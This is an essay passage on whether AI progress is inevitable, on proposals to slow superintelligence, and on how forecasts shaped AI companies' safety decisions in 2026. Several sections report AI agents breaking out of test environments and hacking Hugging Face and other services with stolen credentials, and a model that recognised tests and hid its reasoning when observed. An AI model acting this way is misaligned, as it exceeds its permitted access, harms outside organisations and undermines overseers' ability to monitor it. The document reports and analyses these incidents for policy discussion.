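Even then, silence would be a poor remedy. Another reader, Martin Randall, pointed out that if ordinary training text can make AI dangerous, people need to know this to stop using it unfiltered, and they can't find out without discussing misaligned AI. Silence would help only if writing about dangerous AI were what made the text unsafe, and even then it would come too late, because people have been writing about it for decades. After Kokotajlo asked for a clarification, Turner added a note to the essay telling readers to change how companies train AI, not what people say about it.

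Companies could reduce the risk of forecasts fulfilling themselves by leaving them out of the training data, although a commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* warns that a model which has never read about cheating may be worse at recognising and correcting it. The experiments so far favour keeping the forecasts and adding examples of AI that behaves well.

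## Whether AI development would take the same course whatever anyone does

Kokotajlo thinks AI companies would have found another excuse to race if AI 2027 had never appeared. Technological determinists take a similar view of almost all attempts to steer technology. They think forecasts, laws and safety research change little because physics and competition determine what people build. If they are right, the redundancy argument could rest on the claim that advanced AI will arrive anyway.

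The term "technological determinism" also covers a different claim, that technology shapes society. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Someone can accept this claim while believing that people choose which technologies to build. The blog post *Water Above the Ocean* takes roughly this position. It predicts that governments will treat citizens worse once they no longer need their labour, and therefore calls for people to influence how automation arrives.

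### The case for a fixed course

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that the course of technology itself is fixed. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy. Their argument has three premises:

1. Technologies appear soon after their prerequisites exist, whoever happens to be working on them.
2. People can't permanently hold back a technology that gives its users a large, quick advantage and has no good substitute.
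3. AI that can fully replace human workers is such a technology.

Therefore, people will build AI that replaces human workers, whatever anyone does to prevent it.

Barnett and colleagues support the first premise with examples of inventions that several people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, thought that scientific discoveries were normally made by several people independently, and that those made by only one needed a special explanation.

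Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separated from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

The second premise explains why some restrictions work and others fail. The United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal and gas also produce electricity. Nothing else does what a nuclear weapon does, so several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years, after the software had spread over the internet. Human cloning is only an apparent exception, because a cloned child takes decades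 to grow up, so a country that refuses to clone people loses nothing in the near term.

Barnett and colleagues support the third premise by comparing two ways to clean rooms. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same is true of nearly every job, and that a country that rejects AI will therefore fall far behind the rest.

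Unlike the idle argument, this one gives a cause: if anyone stopped, competition would replace them.

### What simultaneous invention shows

If Alexander Graham Bell had never been born, Elisha Gray would probably have invented the telephone at about the same time. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that few inventors are irreplaceable. It is weaker evidence that somebody makes every invention that becomes possible, because historians can't count the inventions that nobody made.

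A simple model shows how much they could miss. Suppose that in a given period each possible invention has an average of μ successful inventors, who work independently. The chance that exactly k people succeed follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) / k!

If μ is 2, 14% of possible inventions have no inventor, 27% have one, and 59% have two or more working independently. Of the inventions that appear, 69% have several inventors, so multiple discovery is the dominant pattern, as Merton said. But a law that halved everyone's chances would reduce μ to 1 and raise the share with no inventor from 14% to 37%. Over a longer period μ rises again and the missing inventions get made. Multiple discovery is therefore better evidence about whether an invention will eventually arrive than about when, and it is weak evidence about the effect of restrictions on every inventor at once.

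Some of the gaps have lasted a long time. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to the example of the Aztecs by pointing to the wheel. People in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys, and the Maya built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but nobody there used carts. Some historians say this was because they had no animals to pull them. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The wheelbarrow is a better example than the llamas, because Inca roads often climbed mountains by steps. Drago also notes that the Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

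Determinists can reply that Mexico has cars today. Drago objects that this makes their view unfalsifiable, because any missing technology might still arrive later. The objection is fair unless determinists set a deadline, which would make their claim testable. Barnett and colleagues come close to setting one when they estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020 and that OpenAI trained it in 2022. The missing carts would refute a rule that technologies always appear within a few years of becoming possible. A rule that they appear within a few centuries may well be true, but it wouldn't help someone decide what to do before 2030.

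The two-year gap before GPT-4 also covers only the last step. The earlier steps depended on people's choices too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer, though nobody can measure that precisely.

### Technologies that people have held back

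The premise about restraint has a better record, though nuclear weapons support it less clearly than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Countries built them and no agreement has abolished them, but governments have limited how many countries have them and how many weapons they keep. There are nine nuclear powers instead of the fifteen or twenty that Kennedy feared, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

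The research group AI Impacts studies technologies that people had strong incentives to use but avoided or approached with caution (Korzekwa, 2023, *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*). One is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century. A large country would gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year, so it could pay the whole cost and still benefit.

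No large country uses solar geoengineering, though it is cheap and its estimated benefits are enormous. Governments don't know whether the risks are small, because too few scientists have studied them. Most climate scientists oppose the research, which makes it hard to fund, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. A fairly small number of people have therefore held back the technology without a treaty banning it.

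Another case is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and deliberately infect them. Such a trial can give results much sooner than one that waits for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that avoiding challenge trials during the COVID-19 pandemic led to 100,000 to a million deaths and cost at least $1 trillion. British researchers infected volunteers in 2021, but vaccination had already begun.

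These cases show that a large benefit isn't enough to make a technology unstoppable, but they are a poor guide to AI. A country that declines to cool the planet loses nothing to a neighbour that does it, because both get the cooler climate. An AI company that holds back can lose its customers to a rival within months, and a government that holds back may fear losing a war. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for technologies that let one competitor gain at another's expense.

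Military–economic adaptationism, a theory of technological determinism, holds that military and economic competition limits which technologies and ways of organising society can survive. Some states may reject a useful weapon or machine, but over time the states that adopt it conquer them, outgrow them or frighten them into copying it. Over centuries, technology therefore seems to develop by itself, even though people can be seen making choices in any one decade.

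On this theory, technology looks autonomous because of competition, so its course could change if the competition did. Some critics of Barnett and colleagues argue that humanity's ability to act together can also change, and that people are now building tools to improve it, including AI that helps rivals negotiate. Others doubt that civilisation could learn to coordinate in time, since that might take a century and AI may leave only a few years. But slowing AI would require narrower coordination, because a few companies make the most advanced chips and the leading AI developers are in two countries.

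Any agreement would also have to deal with cheating. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and three years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history. A determinist can fairly expect similar cheating under an AI treaty that relies on trust.

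### Whether AI has a substitute

People can sometimes create a substitute for a technology, though Barnett and colleagues treat the lack of one as a fact about the technology itself. Drago gives the example of renewable energy. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal, but governments worried about the climate subsidised them for decades. Both can now compete with fossil fuels on price, so a country can give up some of its coal without giving up electricity.

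Drago hopes for AI that offers a similar alternative to full automation by making human workers productive enough to stay competitive. He expects a large market for it because people will pay to keep their jobs. But he thinks this opportunity may not last, since people who have already lost their jobs can't pay for much.

The comparison is weak because a kettle works equally well on electricity from coal or wind, whereas an AI system that has to wait for a person may always be slower than one that doesn't. Barnett and colleagues could be right that full automation wins in the long run, even if AI that assists people does well for years.

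Drago also argues that AI companies depend on a few exceptionally skilled people, who could refuse to work on full automation. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to raise the offer when the researcher refused. This dependence gives them some power over how AI develops, but perhaps not for long. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that AI was already writing huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI.

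For safety work, though, the substitute could be a safe, fully automated system rather than AI that needs human help. If researchers can make one that costs only slightly more than a dangerous system and works almost as well, nobody has to give up a decisive advantage to use it, and Premise 2 would be no obstacle. Reducing the extra cost of safety also reduces how much restraint developers need.

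### Arrival, timing, order and form

Even if a sound argument shows that AI will arrive, AI could still come earlier or later, before or after the safeguards it needs, and in a safer or more dangerous form.

| | Example from another technology | Safety work that could change this for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether it arrives** | No treaty prevented nuclear weapons | A permanent ban |
| **When it arrives** | China kept silk-making from reaching Europe until about the sixth century | A pause, or limits on computing power |
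| **Whether safeguards come first** | Lifts had safety brakes before builders put up skyscrapers, but cars went without modern seat belts for decades | Developing tests and monitors before the systems that need them |
| **What form it takes** | People kept refrigerators but stopped using CFCs in them | Training models to behave well, and protecting them from theft |

Most safety work aims at timing, order or form, so a proof that someone will build AI might even make it more urgent.

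Barnett and colleagues accept that the timing isn't fixed. They write that barriers "only delay the inevitable", and that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology even if they can't give it up. But a delay can be worth a lot. Suppose advanced AI is certain to arrive, and that it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if safeguards aren't ready and no chance if they are. Suppose also that, without extra research, the safeguards are equally likely to become ready at any time in the next ten years.

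| | Chance that safeguards are ready | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **AI arrives in four years** | 40% | 18% |
| **AI arrives in six years** | 60% | 12% |
| **AI arrives in four years, but safety research goes twice as fast** | 80% | 6% |
| **AI arrives in six years, and safety research goes twice as fast** | 100% | 0% |

AI arrives in every row, but the chance of disaster ranges from 18% to zero. The example assumes that the safeguards work perfectly and that people use the extra time for research, without which the delay would achieve nothing.

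Barnett and colleagues think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, because inventions depend on earlier ones, as telescopes depend on lenses. But this settles the order only where one invention needs the other. Drago points out that bigger shields don't have to come after bigger arrows, and that new computer defenses don't have to come after new attacks. Some AI safeguards, such as protecting models against theft, can also be developed in advance, though others have to wait because nobody can fully test a monitor for a kind of system that doesn't exist yet.

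Even if an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about can still matter. *Water Above the Ocean* compares the countries that left the British Empire. Their independence could have been called inevitable, since Britain was too small to rule them all forever. But Canada and Australia took power gradually and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Anyone working for a more peaceful partition would have been trying to change something that mattered enormously, even though the empire was going to end either way.

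Barnett and colleagues end by inviting software engineers to help them "accelerate the inevitable". Drago argues that people who really thought their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit anyone. He compares them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start one. One can consistently believe that automation is certain and still want it sooner. But if a startup can make automation arrive sooner, other people may be able to delay it.

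They want to hurry because they think full automation would be good. They expect it to produce great wealth and medical cures that extend billions of lives. If they are right, people would die during each year of delay who could have been saved, which is a serious objection to pausing AI. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts this point and opposes a pause by the United States alone, but objects that the essay argues too little for the benefits. Speeding up also leaves society less time to prepare. Whether speed is worth that depends on how large the benefits and risks are, and calling the technology inevitable does not settle the question.

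### A plan to delay superintelligence

*AI 2040* takes a position between the determinists and those who want to stop AI completely. According to Axios' *First look*, it holds that people can't prevent superintelligence from arriving but can slow it down enough to be ready. The scenario describes five options for an American president in the late 2020s, which Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare in order of speed.

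| | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| **Plan D** | Races as fast as possible |
| **Plan C** | Slows down by a few months, so that it stays ahead of China |
| **Plan B** | Slows down and also holds China back, by anything from export controls to missile strikes |
| **Plan A** | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each can check |
| **Plan S** | Agrees with other countries to shut AI development down |

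The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out the plan's four principles. Governments would ban rapid self-improvement by AI, make companies publish how they train their models, let more companies and countries catch up with the leaders, and make the progress reversible in case the agreement collapsed.

The plan assumes that the two governments will try to cheat each other, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how they would check for cheating. Most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could trace others through the manufacturers' sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments would then move those chips, and all new ones, to licensed sites that both sides could inspect. Customers' conversations would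 stay private. Inspectors would not need to read them to check for training, because data centres that only answer users could have connections too slow to train models efficiently.

Reversibility matters because a broken agreement could be worse than none. Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown, and could use all of them once the race resumed. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. The plan therefore gives each side a way to destroy the other's new data centres, for example by having the United States build its centres in Mongolia while China builds its own in Canada.

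Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why the slowdown couldn't last forever:

- Agreements break down. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran within three years, and its last arms control treaty with Russia, New START, expired in 2026.
- A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might reach a dangerous level after a little over ten years.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually a university laboratory might be able to train a dangerous system, and inspectors couldn't watch every laboratory.
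- Waiting leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

These reasons suggest that a delay might last decades rather than centuries, whereas the general claim that progress is unstoppable gives no estimate. The reasons also depend on circumstances that people could change. Astral Codex Ten suggests that people could delay superintelligence until 2100 if necessary, once trustworthy AI was helping to enforce the agreement.

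Others want a complete halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose stopping dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without risks such as human extinction. Kokotajlo mainly objects that a shutdown probably wouldn't last, and that a secret project could overtake everyone who had stopped. But he told 80,000 Hours that he might support one if it proved more stable than Plan A. He and the institute's researchers disagree about which agreement governments would keep, and nobody has tried either.

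The plan's feasibility is its weakest point. The scenario is designed so that the American government makes only good decisions, and it shows that people could delay superintelligence if that happened. Semafor compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The AI Futures Project's own exercises also give determinists some support. It has run about 100 games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In all but about ten, the players started without an agreement. They usually raced, and superintelligence appeared within about a year of game time. In one game, AI systems at several companies recommended a pause, and the chief executives told them to go faster. Most players started from the AI 2027 scenario or a variant, though, so the games aren't independent evidence of what real leaders would do.

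The group puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it happened. But the first figure is a forecast of what governments will decide, so governments can't use it as a reason to reject the plan, just as the company board can't use a forecast of its own vote as a reason to vote that way.

### If someone else will build it

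Barnett and colleagues think the only real choice is whether to speed up automation or wait for others to do it. Many people who work on AI similarly argue that if they don't build it, someone else will, so their own choice makes no difference.

Even if somebody else would build an AI system that one company chose not to build, they might build it later or differently, so the company's choice could still change the course of AI development. Suppose n companies are trying to build a system, each with the same small chance of success every month, and the average wait until the first one succeeds is T years. If one company leaves, the average wait becomes T × n/(n − 1), which adds T/(n − 1) years.

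| Companies at the start | Average wait | Average wait if one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4 years | 8 years |
| **5** | 4 years | 5 years |
| **20** | 4 years | 4 years and 2½ months |

With five companies, one company's decision to leave delays the system by a year on average, even though another company builds it in every case. The real delay could be shorter, because the departing company's staff, chips and customers might go to its rivals. It could also be longer if the rivals depend on copying the company that leaves, although a leader that stops would still lose some of its lead. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones, so an American slowdown would slow China too.

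The argument that AI development would take the same course whatever anyone does works better for an ordinary engineer, whom a large company might replace in a few weeks with someone equally good. It is weakest for the heads of leading companies, but they have a strong reason to use it, since it excuses them from deciding whether to build the system at all.

The belief that someone else will build AI anyway can also be self-fulfilling, as it was for the two countries that each raced because they expected the other to. A company that leaves quietly won't stop such a race, but each company could offer to stop if the others did. The belief is a good reason to seek an agreement before stopping alone, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

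Some companies say they build dangerous technology because a less careful company would otherwise do it. This may be a good reason, but only if who builds AI affects how safe it is. A company that gives this reason can't also say that AI will turn out the same whoever builds it.

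## What forecasts have changed at AI companies

A company that builds AI because it expects a less careful rival would otherwise build it is acting on a forecast. Companies also forecast how capable their own models will become, and in 2026 some slowed down, saying that danger was getting closer. If forecasts persuaded them, forecasting led to safety work rather than giving them a reason to abandon it.

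A forecast changed a company's decision only if the company would have decided differently without it. This is hard to establish because other things can explain the same decision. Suppose a company pauses training a week after an alarming forecast. Its models may also have hacked somebody that month, a test may have found a dangerous new ability, a rival may have paused first, or the company may want good publicity before it sells shares. Each of these things happened in the AI industry between July and November 2026.

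We can't observe what companies would have done in those months without the forecasts, but dates can rule out some explanations, because a forecast can't have caused a decision that came before it. Rules that a company wrote in advance are also useful evidence of what it intended to do, because it had no incident to explain or product to launch when it wrote them.

### Forecasts in company rules

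In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and other leading companies followed with their own versions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

Each threshold is a conditional forecast that if a model has a given capability, it will be too dangerous without specified safeguards. The company doesn't have to know when a model will gain that capability. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes two thresholds from 2025. One was the ability to help a state programme with moderate resources develop chemical or biological weapons. The other was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher.

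In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the policy's third level of protection, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had decided long before what such a finding would require. Without the rule, it would have had to debate safeguards as the launch date approached.

But the rules are easier to change than they look. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that in 2023 the company promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. When Opus 4 came out, the policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated.

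Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended rules of this kind as early products that companies should release, test and keep revising, since waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades. That is a good argument for writing thresholds early, but a company that may revise its rules can also weaken them just when they become expensive to follow.

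Timing also matters because safeguards take time to build. If a safeguard takes nine months to develop and a company expects a model to need it in a year, the company can wait three months before starting. But if the model needs it in six months, even starting today would be too late. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so a company is more likely to expect the need too late than too early.

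Anthropic now also publishes dated goals for its safety work and says how confident it is of meeting them. One goal was to build a system that finds ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do the same. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027, and it finished in October 2026.

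The forecasts with the clearest effect on companies are scaling laws, which they use to plan training. A scaling law relates a model's error in predicting text, L, to the computing power used to train it, C:

L = a × C^(−b)

Researchers fit a curve relating error to computing power in small models, then extend it to larger ones. If error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is computing power, ten times as much computing power reduces the error by about 11%. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error this way from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Few companies would spend billions of dollars on one training run without such a forecast, so it probably affects whether they go ahead. But these forecasts lead companies to build larger models, and they predict average error, not whether a model will learn to hack. Companies can therefore predict a model's cost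 more accurately than its abilities.

A company's spending is also evidence of how strongly it believes its own forecasts. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive predicts "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, and the interview covers whether Anthropic is buying too little computing power given that forecast. A company can believe its forecast and still buy less, because it could go bankrupt if it borrowed heavily and the revenue arrived a year late.

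### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. The old one, which PC Gamer quotes, required the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The new one does not commit the company to stopping unilaterally. Semafor reports that an executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

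This reasoning depends on a forecast that rivals would continue if Anthropic stopped. It also assumes that AI would then be more dangerous than if Anthropic had stayed in the lead. If rivals would have stopped too, or if Anthropic's presence mainly makes them hurry, the old commitment was worth keeping. The forecast probably led Anthropic to loosen its safety rules, but commercial pressure could have produced the same change without it, since pausing costs money whatever rivals do.

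According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 rules also allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. If every company keeps its strict rules only while the others do, one careless company can free all the others to drop theirs.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly instead of quietly breaking the rule later, but argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future agreements between companies harder. The old policy had always allowed revisions, including in response to rivals, so it bound the company less tightly than many readers believed.

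### The July letter and the Hugging Face incident

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it within hours.

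Besides the forecast, an incident had given the signatories a reason to sign. During an internal test, OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services that Fortune (2026) says OpenAI didn't name. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

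Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, thought the agents were pursuing a high score on their task, not carrying out a longer-term plan. Other reports suggest the problem was not limited to OpenAI. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute then recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that two of these involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

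Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, says that the incidents prompted the letter. The signatories didn't mention them, and the organisers may have started earlier, since collecting more than a thousand signatures takes time. The incidents probably made more people willing to sign, but they don't alone explain why the signatories asked for tools to slow automated research, which had not yet run out of control anywhere.

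### Two companies pause training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives three reasons: the Hugging Face incident, early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's own rules, and rapid progress in its research.

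These reasons led to different measures. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, which required no forecast. On 7 August, a test result led it to conclude that Astra might be at the Critical level, and it began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, under a rule written in advance. Monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing power used by the activity being monitored.

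The decision to pause the large run depended most on a forecast, because nobody could yet test the model the run would produce. In The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributes the pause to "the new level of capabilities in front of us". But the forecast might not have been enough without the hacking. A source told Axios that the incident had started a wider change in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely.

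According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. They had found that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. In late September OpenAI halted the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

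Around the beginning of September, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, citing the incidents of late July. Nolan quotes the pseudonymous commentator Roon, who asked whether the pauses were a success for the letter and hoped that companies would act "proactively" next time. That second remark weakens the case for crediting the letter, because companies that were reacting to hacks might have paused without it.

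The pauses are some evidence against the forecast behind Anthropic's change of policy in February, because a major rival slowed down without a law or a treaty, and announced it first. But both pauses lasted weeks and followed incidents that embarrassed the companies, so they are weak evidence that rivals would join a long pause based on a forecast alone.

### Amodei's forecast of harm

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of badly behaved agents would do. A measurement from OpenAI supports the first reason. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work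 (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei combined the two into a forecast, which is a warning in Schubert's sense rather than a prediction. If agents became more capable but no better behaved, within 6 to 12 months a group of them might take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In 2023 Amodei opposed a pause because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 researchers could study deception and cheating in existing models. So Amodei's case for slowing down depended on what researchers could do with the time as well as on the size of the risk. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

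The essay committed Anthropic to only one immediate step, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The other two steps, agreements between companies in democratic countries and then between governments, depended on other people. Altman followed Anthropic that same day by promising evaluators the same access at OpenAI.

Publicity around AI risk may also explain the timing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that an Anthropic researcher had resigned a few days earlier because they believed AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. It is unclear whether the attention this forecast attracted also influenced Amodei's decision, but the accelerating research and the hacking were good reasons to call for a slower race without it.

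### The November delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do. This directly contradicts premise 2 of the redundancy argument. Amodei also forecasts enormous harm if people do too little.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model to research more capable models, though safety research was exempt. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

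Amodei said that no incident caused the training delay, which was meant to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety". Mathur describes how the company was using the time in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal and fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

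The announcement came soon after METR's November estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. That estimate led several forecasters to bring forward their dates for superintelligence, as Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. But these published forecasts can't have caused the original decision to delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, giving protection against theft as the reason. An internal forecast could still have played a part, since Anthropic's staff would have known how fast their research was going before METR published anything.

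A forecast better explains the 14-day wait, which is meant to keep people involved when AI helps to build its successor. Amodei says that AI can't yet do this alone but may be able to soon. No accident of that kind had happened for Anthropic to respond to. The wait also helps Anthropic argue for a law, because Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Even so, a company that expected no such danger would have had little reason to propose either the wait or the law.

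### How much time the delay buys

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. In the group's model, AI systems speed up the research that leads to better systems. Under the delay, Anthropic's researchers go without one new system for six weeks but continue to work with the existing ones.

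Six weeks without the new model can set research back by only a few days. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, working without it for 42 days loses 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. These are not the group's own figures, and its model of the delay is far more detailed. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

The wait before using new models has a larger effect because it slows every round of improvement. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout the period when AI was speeding up its own development, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants by law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the law took effect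 in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, since six weeks is a long delay for a product that competes with a rival's, even if it hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous.

The estimate also leaves out most of what Anthropic wanted the time for. In the earlier example of AI that might arrive before its safeguards are ready, postponing AI by 2.5 days reduces the risk by about 0.02 percentage points. If the transferred staff doubled the speed of safety research for six weeks, the extra 42 days of progress would reduce the risk by about 0.35 points, or 17 times as much. The value of the pause depends more on how much the transfers speed up the research than on the delay itself,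 and nobody has measured that speedup.

The 2 to 3 days also don't include the effect of other companies copying Anthropic, which Amodei considers the main benefit of acting first. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. No rival has yet matched the training delay, so imitation may add nothing to its effect.

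Holding back finished models could also slow Chinese companies, because they learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them. Anthropic's pause on releases could therefore slow some of its competitors, though they could still learn from OpenAI's and Google's models.

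### Whether it was marketing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. Some critics think the company's warnings of danger were meant to help sell the shares. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes readings of the September essay that range from a marketing ploy to a proposal that does not go nearly far enough. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain favorable regulations. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging that the company's leaders believed what they said.

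Tech Trenches makes the best case for doubting the stated reason for the November delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and only the company decides when its security is good enough to begin. The prospectus listed the delay as a risk to investors, but after the offering Amodei presented it as leadership on safety. The products still arrived on time, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after the September essay and two more models ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. A critic quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) suspects that Anthropic missed its schedule and described the delay in flattering terms.

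OpenAI faced similar suspicions in August. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, Liu (2026) describes readers who wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a disappointing training run. Outsiders have no easy way to tell whether a company paused for safety or because of disappointing results.

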